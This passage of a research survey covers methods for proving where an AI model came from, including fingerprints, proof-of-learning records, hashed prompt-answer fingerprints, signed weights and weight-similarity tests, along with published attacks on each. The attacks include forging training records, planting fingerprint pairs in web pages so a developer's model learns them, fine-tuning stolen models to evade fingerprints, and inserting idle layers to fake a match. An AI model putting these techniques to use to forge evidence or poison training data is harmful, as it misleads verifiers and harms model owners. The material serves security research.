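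Against ModelDiff, one of these methods, the attack reduced the distance between unrelated models in a dog-breed task from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models now looked more like copies than the real copies did. The attack was less successful against another method, Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the copies' average of 0.095.

FIT-Print gives the accuser less freedom by requiring the model's outputs to encode a target registered beforehand. In the main experiments, this was a 16 × 16 black-and-white logo, or 256 bits. The owner adjusts the test images until the model and several modified copies of it produce the logo. In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, the verifier gets each bit by showing the suspect model an image before and after the adjustment and checking whether the similarity between the two outputs is above or below a fixed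 cut-off.

The verifier declares a match if no more than 31.6% of the bits are wrong, or 80 out of 256. If an unrelated model's bits were like coin tosses, 128 would be wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 80 is six standard deviations below that average, so the probability of 80 or fewer wrong bits would be less than one in a billion.

In the experiments, FIT-Print recognised all 48 models that the researchers had made by copying, fine-tuning or otherwise reusing four originals. It gave no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models, while five earlier black-box methods had false-alarm rates between 4% and 40%. The 144 comparisons paired each original with the 36 models made from the other three, so they covered only 48 different models. Even if all the comparisons were independent, zero false alarms in 144 would be compatible with an underlying rate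 of about 2%.

The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful. When the verifier could see only the model's top answer, unrelated models in FIT-ModelDiff got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong, not 50%. If each bit independently had that error rate, about 3.5% of unrelated models would pass at the 31.6% threshold. None did in the test, but one in a billion is not a realistic estimate for this setting.

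Shao and colleagues also tried to make a false claim against FIT-Print. They adjusted the test images using several unrelated models at once, hoping that the logo would appear in others. The other models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved that the method resists false claims, and that they do not know whether it can work for diffusion models.

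In this attack, the accuser tried to make unrelated models produce a fixed target. An accuser who can choose the target could instead find images for which many models already produce the same bits, then register those bits as the target. The verifier could not reject the target just for looking random, since FIT-Print worked equally well when the target was random noise. A registry could prevent this by assigning the targets itself.

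### Evidence that fits too many models

Unlike a copied camera fingerprint, a false claim uses nothing from the victim, so a check like the triangle test would have no source samples to find. But evidence made to fit a model nobody has trained yet will usually fit many other models too. The verifier can detect this by checking the evidence against independent models, much as comparing several phones of the same model exposes an accidental PRNU match.

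This check depends on a timestamp. If the accuser can file evidence after the victim's model appears, they can query that model and look for mistakes that only it makes. The verifier's independent models would not match, so the evidence would look genuine.

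## 2021–2026: records made when a model is trained or released

Besides filing a timestamped fingerprint, developers can establish evidence in advance by recording the training, using a hash to bind secret prompts to their answers, and signing the finished weights. Upstage's training records settled the dispute over Solar when the LayerNorm factors could not, but anyone who doubts a developer's honesty also needs a way to check that such records are true.

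### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to check them. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the developer takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on those examples (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in that direction. For a proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights every k steps as checkpoints and logs the training settings and the examples in each batch. The developer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

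The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the logged batches, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the next checkpoint W. The record passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance δ has to be above zero because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and this changes the rounding errors.

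Repeating all the steps would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only the largest changes between checkpoints in each pass through the data. Changes tend to be small in honest training, while someone who pieces together a false record may need a large one to reach the stolen weights. The computation saved can be modest. With 390 steps per pass and a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one change per pass means repeating about a quarter of the training.

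The verifier must also check where training began. If the developer started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether the first checkpoint looks like a random draw. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start. Without these checks, a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps, record them truthfully, and claim that the stolen weights were a random start.

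Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who has only the final weights and the training data cannot produce a convincing record with less computation than training took. They supported this with experiments and an analysis of how hard it is to run training backwards, but they did not rule out other ways of forging a record.

### Cheap false records

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a method that works without running training backwards. The thief draws random initial weights from the required distribution, then rearranges them so that the largest is where the stolen model's largest weight is, the second largest is where its second largest is, and so on. Rearranging the weights does not change their distribution, so they still pass the statistical test, but they are now much closer to the stolen ones.

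The thief then places the other checkpoints at equal intervals between the initial weights and the stolen weights, each within δ of the next. Finally, the thief alters the training images slightly until training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats the steps from any checkpoint, the resulting weights are therefore still within δ of the next checkpoint, and the record passes.

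In the experiments, honest training took 78,000 gradient calculations. Each step in the false record took 31, with one for the step itself and three for each of ten rounds of altering the images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a false record of just over 1,000 steps matched or beat the honest one on all four distance measures tested. It took about 31,000 calculations, or 40% as many as honest training. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, the basic attack succeeded only with records of 1,300 to 1,700 steps, since longer ones took more time to make than honest training. The changes to the images were invisible. The attack also worked when the thief and the owner used entirely different photographs, so the verifier could not expose it by looking for altered copies of the owner's data.

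Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this attack depends on a loose test. It failed on CIFAR-100 when they made both the tolerance and the interval between checkpoints, which the verifier controls, ten times smaller. But they also found attacks that need less computation and that tighter settings do not stop. In one, the thief makes the recorded changes so small that they and the verifier's recomputed changes are all far below δ, so the difference between them is below δ too. In another, the thief includes some large changes that came from real training. The verifier checks only the largest changes, so it never checks the false ones.

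The first of these attacks works because δ stays the same however small the changes are. Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks with them:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the recomputed one. With α = 1, the two changes also have to point within 60 degrees of each other, because their difference is the shortest side of the triangle they form. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. Nobody could prove that it would stop future ones, because it is an open question whether knowing a model's final weights makes it cheaper to find a valid training path to them.

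### Checking the training data

Proof-of-learning is designed to stop a thief who wants to use less computation than the owner did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer who trained the model but lies about the data, perhaps to hide texts on hacking from a regulator. This developer has the true weights and plenty of computing power, so it is not enough to make a false record take a lot of computation. They propose checks that take little enough computation to run on the whole record, so that only the suspicious parts need to be recomputed.

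Their main check uses the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorised an example d by

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. In a truthful record, M should rise most sharply between the checkpoints just before and just after the model trained on d, and then gradually decline. Experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Pythia showed this pattern on average, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. Checkpoints that somebody simply made up should not have it.

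The verifier can also use this measure to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier calculates how much M rose for a set of unseen examples and notes the cut-off for the lowest tenth. Few of the claimed examples should fall below that cut-off if the developer trained on all of them, and about a tenth should if the developer trained on none. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40%.

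The developer must also commit beforehand to the random seed that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, they could choose initial weights close to the finished model, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, or arrange the data to steer training towards it.

Choi and colleagues report that the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They describe the checks as heuristics rather than proofs. A developer who hides only a few documents would almost certainly escape detection. The verifier also has to see the training data and the weights, which companies may be unwilling to show anyone.

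### Forged batches and rounding errors

A developer can also lie about data by altering a true record, which is called data forging. The developer replaces a batch in the record with different examples that would have changed the weights by almost the same amount, and blames the small discrepancy on rounding. The altered record could support a false claim that the model never learned from a copyrighted book, or that the developer has removed somebody's personal data from the model.

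Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether the discrepancy is small enough to pass as rounding error. They trained four small networks, repeated the recorded steps to measure the error that occurs without forgery, and forged batches with the published attacks. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error measured without forgery. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, it was still about 100 times larger.

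Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect. With bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in an honest training run. Replacement worked best for examples that the model already predicted well, because they barely affect the weights. But a forger has to replace an example every time it occurs in the record, and one that is easy to replace late in training could be hard to replace early on.

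If the verifier can repeat the steps exactly, any error is suspicious. Suliman and colleagues found zero error in honest records when they used the same processor and software and fixed the order of the calculations. No published forging attack can pass that test. Suliman and colleagues suspect that an exact forgery made of valid images would be computationally infeasible to find, but they have not proved it.

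Exact repetition also depends on the hardware. With the order of calculations fixed, two different Nvidia processors still disagreed by about 10⁻⁶. When the order was not fixed, they disagreed by about 10⁻⁷, and repeated runs on a single processor differed by about 10⁻⁸. A verifier who sets the tolerance from tests on one machine could therefore reject a genuine record from another. The largest network in the study had 5.7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a small modern language model, so these discrepancies may be quite different in large training runs.

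### Chain & Hash

A developer who does not want to reveal training records can instead plant secret prompts and answers in the model. The verifier then needs to know that the claimant planted the answers and did not just find odd ones in someone else's model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) address this in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* by using a hash to choose the answers.

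The owner writes k questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner calculates

Hᵢ = Hash(question i, all k questions, all 256 answers)

and uses the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, to select an answer from the list. Changing one question changes the hashes for all of them, so the owner cannot adjust the pairs one at a time. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give the selected answers. In a dispute, the owner reveals the questions and the list, and the verifier recalculates the hashes and puts the questions to the suspect model.

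If an unrelated model happens to answer every question with something from the list, each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of being the selected one. The chance that all k match is (1/256)ᵏ, which for ten questions is about one in 10²⁴. But the proposed test requires only two matches out of ten. The chance of at least two is

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067,

or about one in 1,500. Russinovich and colleagues give a lower figure of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 22,000, because a model can also give answers that are not on the list. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a match per question, which is higher than any they measured in unmarked models.

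Both figures assume that the claimant has only one try. Suppose someone wants to claim an innocent model and finds ten questions that the model naturally answers with phrases from the list. Reordering the list changes all the hashes, which selects new answers for all ten questions without another query to the model. It would take about 1,500 reorderings on average to get two matches, which a computer could do almost instantly. Russinovich and colleagues describe forgery without fine-tuning as computationally infeasible. That is reasonable if all ten answers must match, but with the two-match rule it holds only if claimants have to fix their questions and list before they can query the model.

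Requiring five matches would raise the average number of reorderings to about 4.4 billion, but more thieves would go undetected. After GPT-4o paraphrased a marked model's outputs, only two of the ten fingerprints remained. Paraphrasing the questions instead reduced the fingerprint's strength from 99% to 79%.

The other tests covered four models with up to 13 billion parameters. A thief can give a model a standing instruction that changes its style, such as "talk like a pirate". Such instructions initially destroyed the fingerprint in all the chat models tested. Training the models on the questions together with many such instructions largely solved the problem. The fingerprint's strength stayed above 99% for questions made of random text and averaged 83% for natural-looking ones, though a thief can filter out random questions more easily.

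After one chat model was fine-tuned further on medical conversations, a 99% chance of finding two matches took at most 25 trials. For a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the worst case was 270 trials. Storing the weights at lower precision made almost no difference.

A thief can also add a second fingerprint to a stolen model. Russinovich and colleagues would settle the resulting ownership dispute by checking which fingerprints are in the earliest public version. This works if the owner published the model first, but if the thief stole unreleased weights, the earliest public version may be the thief's and contain both fingerprints. The owner then needs a dated record from before the theft.

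### Front-running

An earlier date can mislead too. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose that developers search a finished model for strange prompts that it answers consistently, then publish hashes of the prompts and answers before releasing the model. They also analyse how an attacker could obtain an earlier date than the developer.

The attacker invents a prompt and an answer, publishes a timestamped hash of the pair, and posts the pair on public web pages. A developer who collects training data from the web may include those pages, and the model then learns to give the planted answer. When the developer releases the model, the attacker reveals the pair and claims ownership. The attacker's hash is older than the developer's because the developer could look for fingerprints only after training.

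To estimate how much text an attacker would have to plant, Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single pair until it always gave the planted answer. Longer fingerprints needed more training steps, but even the longest needed fairly few. They treat the number of steps as a lower limit on the number of copies an attacker would need. The attacker might need many more, because the copies would be mixed with an enormous amount of other text. They recommend that developers use longer fingerprints and remove duplicates from their training data, though an attacker could try to keep the copies from being removed by varying the text around each one.

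Chain & Hash does not prevent front-running. The attacker can use the hash to select the answers, as an honest owner would, and then plant them. Chain & Hash's rule for settling disputes assumes that only someone who fine-tunes the model can give it a fingerprint, but here the developer unknowingly adds the attacker's fingerprint.

Testing the evidence on independent models exposes a false claim made with adversarial examples, but front-running can also defeat this check. A planted pair matches only models whose developers collected the attacker's pages. If several rival companies did so, all their models would match and the attacker's claim would look absurd, but if only one did, the match would look genuine. That developer would then have to search its training data for the revealed prompt and show that it came from the web. Dated hashes of the training data, as in a proof-of-learning,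 would help show that the developer had not added the prompt after the accusation.

### Signed weight files

Signing applies to the model itself and doesn't require secret prompts. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. A model usually consists of several files, so the software calculates a hash of each and signs the list of hashes. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

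Signing protects users from altered files, but it does little to expose theft. A thief can sign the weights with a new key or release them unsigned, which is not suspicious while many legitimate models are unsigned. The date in a public log can help an owner answer a rival's later claim, because it shows that the owner had those exact weights by then. It does not show that whoever logged the weights trained them, since a thief could log stolen weights first.

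Model-sharing platforms could hold some of the evidence. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that these platforms keep records for the original model, including its initial weights, so that a false claimant cannot alter them. The verifier then has to trust the platform, and the method does not help with a model whose developer never deposited records.

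### Proofs of limited change

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) presents a way to connect a fine-tuned model to the original, which the original's signature cannot do. Suppose a cloud company fine-tunes a customer's model and has agreed to make only certain kinds of changes. The company publishes commitments to both sets of weights and a zero-knowledge proof that the difference between them is within the agreed limits. The proof does not reveal either set of weights.

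One possible limit is on the rank of the change. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which build the change to a large grid of weights by multiplying two much smaller grids. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 grid is determined by about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Another possible limit is on the number of weights that may change. These restrictions make short proofs possible. Shang and Chen show that without some such structure, a proof whose security does not depend on computational assumptions would have to grow in proportion to the model.

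The whole proof for a model with 7 billion parameters was 3.8 megabytes. It took 8.2 minutes to make and about a third of a second to check. The rank test detected changes that exceeded the permitted rank of 8 more than 99.999% of the time.

The method for limiting the overall size of the change is less convincing. The argument for it assumes that a limit on one measure of a grid's size, the spectral norm, also applies to another, the Frobenius norm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, the Frobenius norm can be up to 64 times the spectral norm. The tests for rank and for the number of changed weights do not use this argument.

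A valid proof of low-rank change would be strong evidence that two models share weights, because the difference between independently trained models should not be low-rank. The dates of the commitments would have to show which model came first. Shang and Chen also warn that a change within the limits can still make a model behave harmfully. Like a signature, the proof requires cooperation, and a company that has secretly copied a model has no reason to provide it.

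### Signed photographs

Camera makers tried signatures well before model developers did. Canon and Nikon sold cameras that could attach authentication data to each picture, calculated with a secret key inside the camera. In November 2010, the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the keys from Canon cameras. It used them to authenticate doctored pictures, which Canon's verification system accepted as originals. In April 2011, ElcomSoft announced that it had done the same with Nikon's system. Anyone who bought a camera also had the key, so ElcomSoft could do this without breaking the cryptography.

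Nikon's newer system uses content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. In September 2025, a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture from another source if the user combined it with a new one in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Unlike the earlier attack, this did not require extracting a key. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, which also affected honest photographers' credentials.

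Model developers are less exposed to the first kind of failure because they can keep their signing keys on their own servers instead of in a product they sell. The 2025 failure, in which the camera produced a valid signature for a picture it had not taken, is more relevant to them. A developer's signing system will also sign weights that somebody has tampered with or copied from a competitor. Training records have the same weakness, because a hash and a timestamp preserve a record whether or not it is true. The verifier still has to repeat some of the training to check it.

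## 2023–2026: fingerprints read from language-model weights

A developer accused of copying may have no training records, or may refuse to share them. If both models' weights are available, a verifier can compare them directly, as Ko did with Solar and GLM. Since 2023, researchers have developed fingerprints that survive long further training and that a thief cannot hide just by rearranging the weights. These fingerprints work very well on public models, but only a few experiments have tested whether someone can forge them. None of the fingerprints shows which of two related models came first.

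### Different weights, identical outputs

Many different sets of weights produce the same model, so listing two models' weights in the same order and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists fails as a way to compare them. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products.

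| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Units swapped | −1, 2 | −4, 3 | 6 | −4 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, −1 | 1.5, −4 | 6 | −4 |

Swapping the units changes only their order, yet the cosine similarity between the four original weights and the four swapped weights is −0.93. In the last version, halving an output weight cancels out doubling the input weight. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and large language models have thousands of units in each layer.

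Language models also contain pairs of matrices that a thief can change together. In each layer, the model multiplies its internal representation of each word by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by another matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of one word's query and another's key determines how much the first word's representation draws on the second's. If the rows of H are the representations of all the words, these dot products are H W_Q W_Kᵀ Hᵀ. For any invertible matrix C,

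(H W_Q C)(H W_K (C⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = H W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Hᵀ = H W_Q W_Kᵀ Hᵀ,

so the thief can multiply W_Q by C and W_K by (C⁻¹)ᵀ without affecting the outputs.

Many recent models restrict the choice of C because they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position in the text. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *AWM* which changes are still possible. A thief can apply certain rotations to the queries and keys. A thief can also reorder the numbers in the internal representations, reverse their signs or multiply them all by a constant, and then adjust the rest of the model to match.

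Tang and colleagues reordered these numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. It was still the same model, but the cosine similarity between its old and new weights was 0.04, close to the average of 0.03 for unrelated models.

### Matching the models before comparing them

Zeng and colleagues' method, AWM, first undoes the reordering. It starts with the embedding matrix, which has a row for each token (a word or part of a word) and a column for each number in the internal representation. Using only tokens that both models have, AWM calculates the cosine similarity between every column of model A's matrix and every column of model B's. If B is a shuffled copy of A, each column of B will be nearly identical to one column of A, perhaps with its sign reversed. A standard algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. AWM then uses the sign of each pair's similarity to determine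 which columns need their signs flipped.

AWM applies this pairing to W_Q and W_K in every layer and compares the results using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a matrix X, the product XXᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs of rows. Multiplying X by a rotation U leaves these dot products unchanged, because XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA measures how similar the two models' dot products are, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which rotation a thief used.

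The ordinary version of CKA can be badly misleading when the matrices have many more columns than rows. Tang and colleagues got a score of 0.976 for two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. A corrected version, which leaves out each row's dot product with itself, gave 0.001. AWM uses a corrected version, and its final score is

S = Σ(|s_Q| + |s_K|) / 2L,

where s_Q and s_K are the CKA scores for the two matrices in each layer and L is the number of layers.

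Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of related models, ten for each of six ways of reusing a model. These were fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning (removing parts of the model), and upcycling, which turns a model into a larger one with several alternative versions of some layers. Every related pair scored higher than all 90 unrelated pairs, which scored at most 1.5%.

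The margin varied widely. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B mostly scored above 99%, but the published results imply a score of about 38% for a Qwen2.5 model after training on another 5.5 trillion tokens, and only about 4% for a one-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3 8B. The 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, a small sample for deciding whether a score of 4% is reliable evidence of copying.

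*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates numbers that reordering and paired changes do not affect, so it needs no matching. In W_Q W_Kᵀ, the matrix C cancels out, and reordering the rows and columns does not change the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. In W_Qᵀ W_K, the reordering cancels out, and C leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers and rescales each list to a standard length. It classifies two models as related if the absolute differences between their lists add up to less than 24.

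SELF was 99.6% accurate on a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the highest accuracy on this benchmark, so 99.6% is probably a slight overestimate. Accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26.

### P-values from shuffled units

AWM and SELF both need a threshold, and setting it requires a collection of unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a false-alarm rate from only the two models being compared, using the fact that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary.

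Training starts from random weights, and the usual algorithms treat all the hidden units in a layer alike. If the developer had shuffled the units before training, the result would have been the same model with its units shuffled. All orders were therefore equally likely. The verifier calculates the similarity between models A and B, then shuffles A's units T times and recalculates it each time. If the models are independent, A's real order should match B no better than the shuffled ones do. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

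p = (1 + number of shuffles that score higher than the real order) / (T + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles scores higher, p is 0.001. Independent models would produce a p-value this low only once in 1,000 comparisons.

Getting much smaller p-values this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with a similar one in B and check whether the positions of paired units are correlated. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, each unit usually pairs with the one in the same position, whereas the pairing is random if the models are independent. In a layer of 10,000 units, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a connection.

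The researchers compared 21 models that have the same architecture as Llama 2, and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

These p-values are valid whatever data the developers used, so the test should not produce extra false alarms when two models learned from the same web pages or when one learned from the other's answers. That rules out most innocent reasons for a match, but two models could still match because they started from the same random weights. This could happen if two developers ran the same open-source code with its default random seed, and the test might then flag their models as related although neither had copied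 the other. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SeedPrints* that traces of the random starting weights persist through long training and can identify the seed.

A thief can defeat the p-value by shuffling the units of a stolen model. Zhu and colleagues therefore have another test, which matches units by their activity before comparing the models. It does not produce exact p-values, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The results were close to zero for every related pair, even when the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. However, 141 pairs are too few to show whether independent models score below 0.001 once in 1,000 times or five times as often. The test can also find the parts that two models share. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B the developers had kept when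 they cut it down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

### Following a text through the layers

A verifier can also give both models the same texts and compare their internal activity. REEF does this, but its similarity scores for unrelated models are too high. Tang and colleagues therefore developed TrFP, which measures how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer.

The verifier uses 200 secret test texts, called probes. For each probe, let h₀ be the representation of the last token before the first layer and hₗ its representation after l layers. TrFP records three numbers for the layer that turns hₗ into hₗ₊₁:

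- the relative size of the change, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the difference from the previous layer, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

Reordering the numbers in a representation does not change its length, so it does not affect these measurements. TrFP subtracts from each measurement the average for all the probes at that layer, much as camera examiners subtract row and column averages, and then puts the three measurements on a common scale. It calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of three measurements for each probe and layer. The score is the average of these similarities, and 0.5 or more counts as a match. If one model has more layers, TrFP compares layers at the same relative depth.

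Tang and colleagues tested 56 models from seven families. The 98 related pairs scored 0.89 on average and the 672 unrelated pairs 0.25, and TrFP classified them all correctly. At the same threshold, REEF misclassified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. But seven families form only 21 pairs of different families, so the 672 comparisons provide much less evidence than 672 independent ones would.

Some activity fingerprints match models from the same family, not only models that share weights. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that are active together and found strong matches between Qwen models of different sizes. A developer can train two sizes separately on similar data, so such a match does not prove that anyone copied weights.

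Tang and colleagues also tried to evade TrFP. They assumed that a thief knows exactly how it works but not which probes the verifier will use. The thief fine-tunes the stolen model to minimise

L_task + λL_evade,

where L_task measures how badly the model predicts text and L_evade is its TrFP similarity to the original. A larger λ gives more weight to evasion. The thief calculated the similarity on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, while the verifier's secret probes came from ToxiGen, a collection of texts about toxic language.

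In 1,000 training steps on each of two models, the attack drove the similarity on the thief's own probes close to −1, the lowest possible score, but similarity on the verifier's probes never fell below 0.5. Increasing λ mostly made the models worse at their normal tasks. TrFP's resistance to this attack therefore depends on keeping the probes secret, and a verifier who reveals them in a dispute needs new ones for the next case. The thief in this experiment practised on only one collection. Someone who used thousands of texts from many sources might do better against secret probes.

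### Toolkits and benchmark results

Two free toolkits combine several such comparisons. One, described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), reads 100–300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model's files, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. If it estimates a probability between 50% and 90% that one model descends from another, it reports only that the two may belong to the same family.

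modelDNA can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which developers make by averaging the weights of several others. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and xᵢ the corresponding sample from parent i, then

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ,

where the proportions αᵢ add up to 1. The parents usually come from one base model and are almost identical, so ordinary regression cannot separate them. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base model's weights first and work with what each parent's fine-tuning changed. For a model called Monarch-7B, they estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Its developer had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

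The networking company Cisco offers the other toolkit, Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the models' published specifications. If that comparison is inconclusive, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1 and counts 0.70 or more as a match. The measurements include a direct comparison of weights and a comparison of the normalisation layers, the layers that misled Ko. Cisco leaves shared vocabularies out of the score because independently trained models often use the same vocabulary.

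Cisco tested the toolkit on 111 pairs and reported four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers and half the width, or replacing the whole vocabulary. The table compares the toolkit with the other methods.

| Method | Test set | Errors | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs | None | A heavily pruned model scored about 4% |
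| SELF | 65 models from seven families | 0.4% | It missed a model that contained a small share of another's weights |
| TrFP | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | None | Merging lowered the average similarity to about 0.81 |
| modelDNA | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | None | It cannot compare models with different numbers of layers |
| Model Provenance Kit | 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs | 4 | Drastic distillation and new vocabularies |

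In these tests, developers had fine-tuned, pruned, merged or compressed most of the related models for ordinary reasons. Tong and colleagues warn that relationships are much easier to detect after fine-tuning than in other situations, so success on fine-tuned models may give a false sense of safety. The results are even weaker evidence about forgery, because none of the unrelated models in the benchmarks had been made to match another.

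### Forging a fingerprint from open weights

A forger who has downloaded a model's weights can calculate its fingerprint exactly, so the forgery has none of the estimation errors that the triangle test detects.

Anyone who wants to connect an open model's developer with a harmful product can fine-tune the model to be harmful. A verifier will then correctly conclude that the product descends from the open model, although the open model's developer had no part in making the product. Forgery is necessary only if a model has to behave like one model but match the fingerprint of another, as when a seller wants a cheap model to look like a relative of a famous one.

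The easiest fingerprints to forge are those that reduce each matrix to a single number. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group HonestAGI accused Huawei using one such method, which records the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer. Besides W_Q and W_K, each layer has matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what information passes between words. A forger can double W_Q and halve W_K, or double W_V and halve W_O, without changing the model's outputs. Doubling W_Q, W_K and W_V together and halving the scaling factors applied just before them also leaves the outputs unchanged. By choosing multipliers for each layer, the forger could make three of the four curves of standard deviations match those of any model with the same number of layers. This follows from the algebra and requires no training, though no one appears to have published an experiment testing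 it. The forgery would not fool AWM or SELF, which ignore such changes of scale.

A forger could also copy the victim's real weights into another model. In the two-unit network, adding a third unit with any input weight and an output weight of zero leaves the outputs unchanged. Entire layers can be idle in the same way. Each layer adds its result to the representation it receives, so a layer whose output weights are all zero passes the representation on unchanged. SELF reads only W_Q and W_K from the first eight layers, so a forger could put eight idle layers at the front of an unrelated model and fill them with the victim's W_Q and W_K. If the matrices are the same size, the distance between the fingerprints would be exactly zero. A 32-layer model would grow to 40 layers but give the same answers as before.

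AWM would be harder to fool, because the forger would have to arrange the rows of the transplanted matrices to match the pairing that AWM finds in the embeddings, and would probably need to copy every layer of the victim's model. Again, nobody appears to have published an experiment that tested this.

Verifiers can look for idle layers by removing them one at a time and checking whether the outputs change. TrFP's measurements would also reveal them, because ρ would be zero. Transplanting layers that do useful work is harder, because they would receive representations from layers they had never trained with. The forger would have to train the combined model until the parts worked together. The result would really contain part of the victim's model, and Zhu and colleagues' test for shared parts should find it. Whether such a model "descends" from the victim's depends partly on how descent is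 defined.

Adding layers could also help a forger raise a model's score in Model Provenance Kit. When the toolkit cannot make one of its comparisons, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that comparison out and counts the others more heavily. Suppose all five comparisons count equally, four score 0.8 and the direct comparison of weights scores 0. The total is 0.64, below the threshold. If adding a layer prevented the direct comparison, the total would rise to 0.8. modelDNA instead replaces a missing score with the average for unrelated models, so a forger would gain less by preventing a comparison.

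In the most direct published test of forgery, the SELF experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5 7B. In some runs they also trained it to keep predicting ordinary text well. The distance between the fingerprints started at 57.4 and was still about 52.7 after 15 training steps, far from the 24 needed for a match. By then the model was useless, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as high as 4,071 on one test. The researchers considered anything above 60 unacceptable. The experiments show that a simple attack on SELF fails for one pair of models, but they don't cover idle layers, which would change the fingerprint without any training.

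Nobody seems to have tried to forge a TrFP match. The evasion experiment suggests forgery may be possible if the forger knows the probes, since training moved the score on known probes to −1. But forging a match is harder than evading one, because many different changes will move a model away from a fingerprint.

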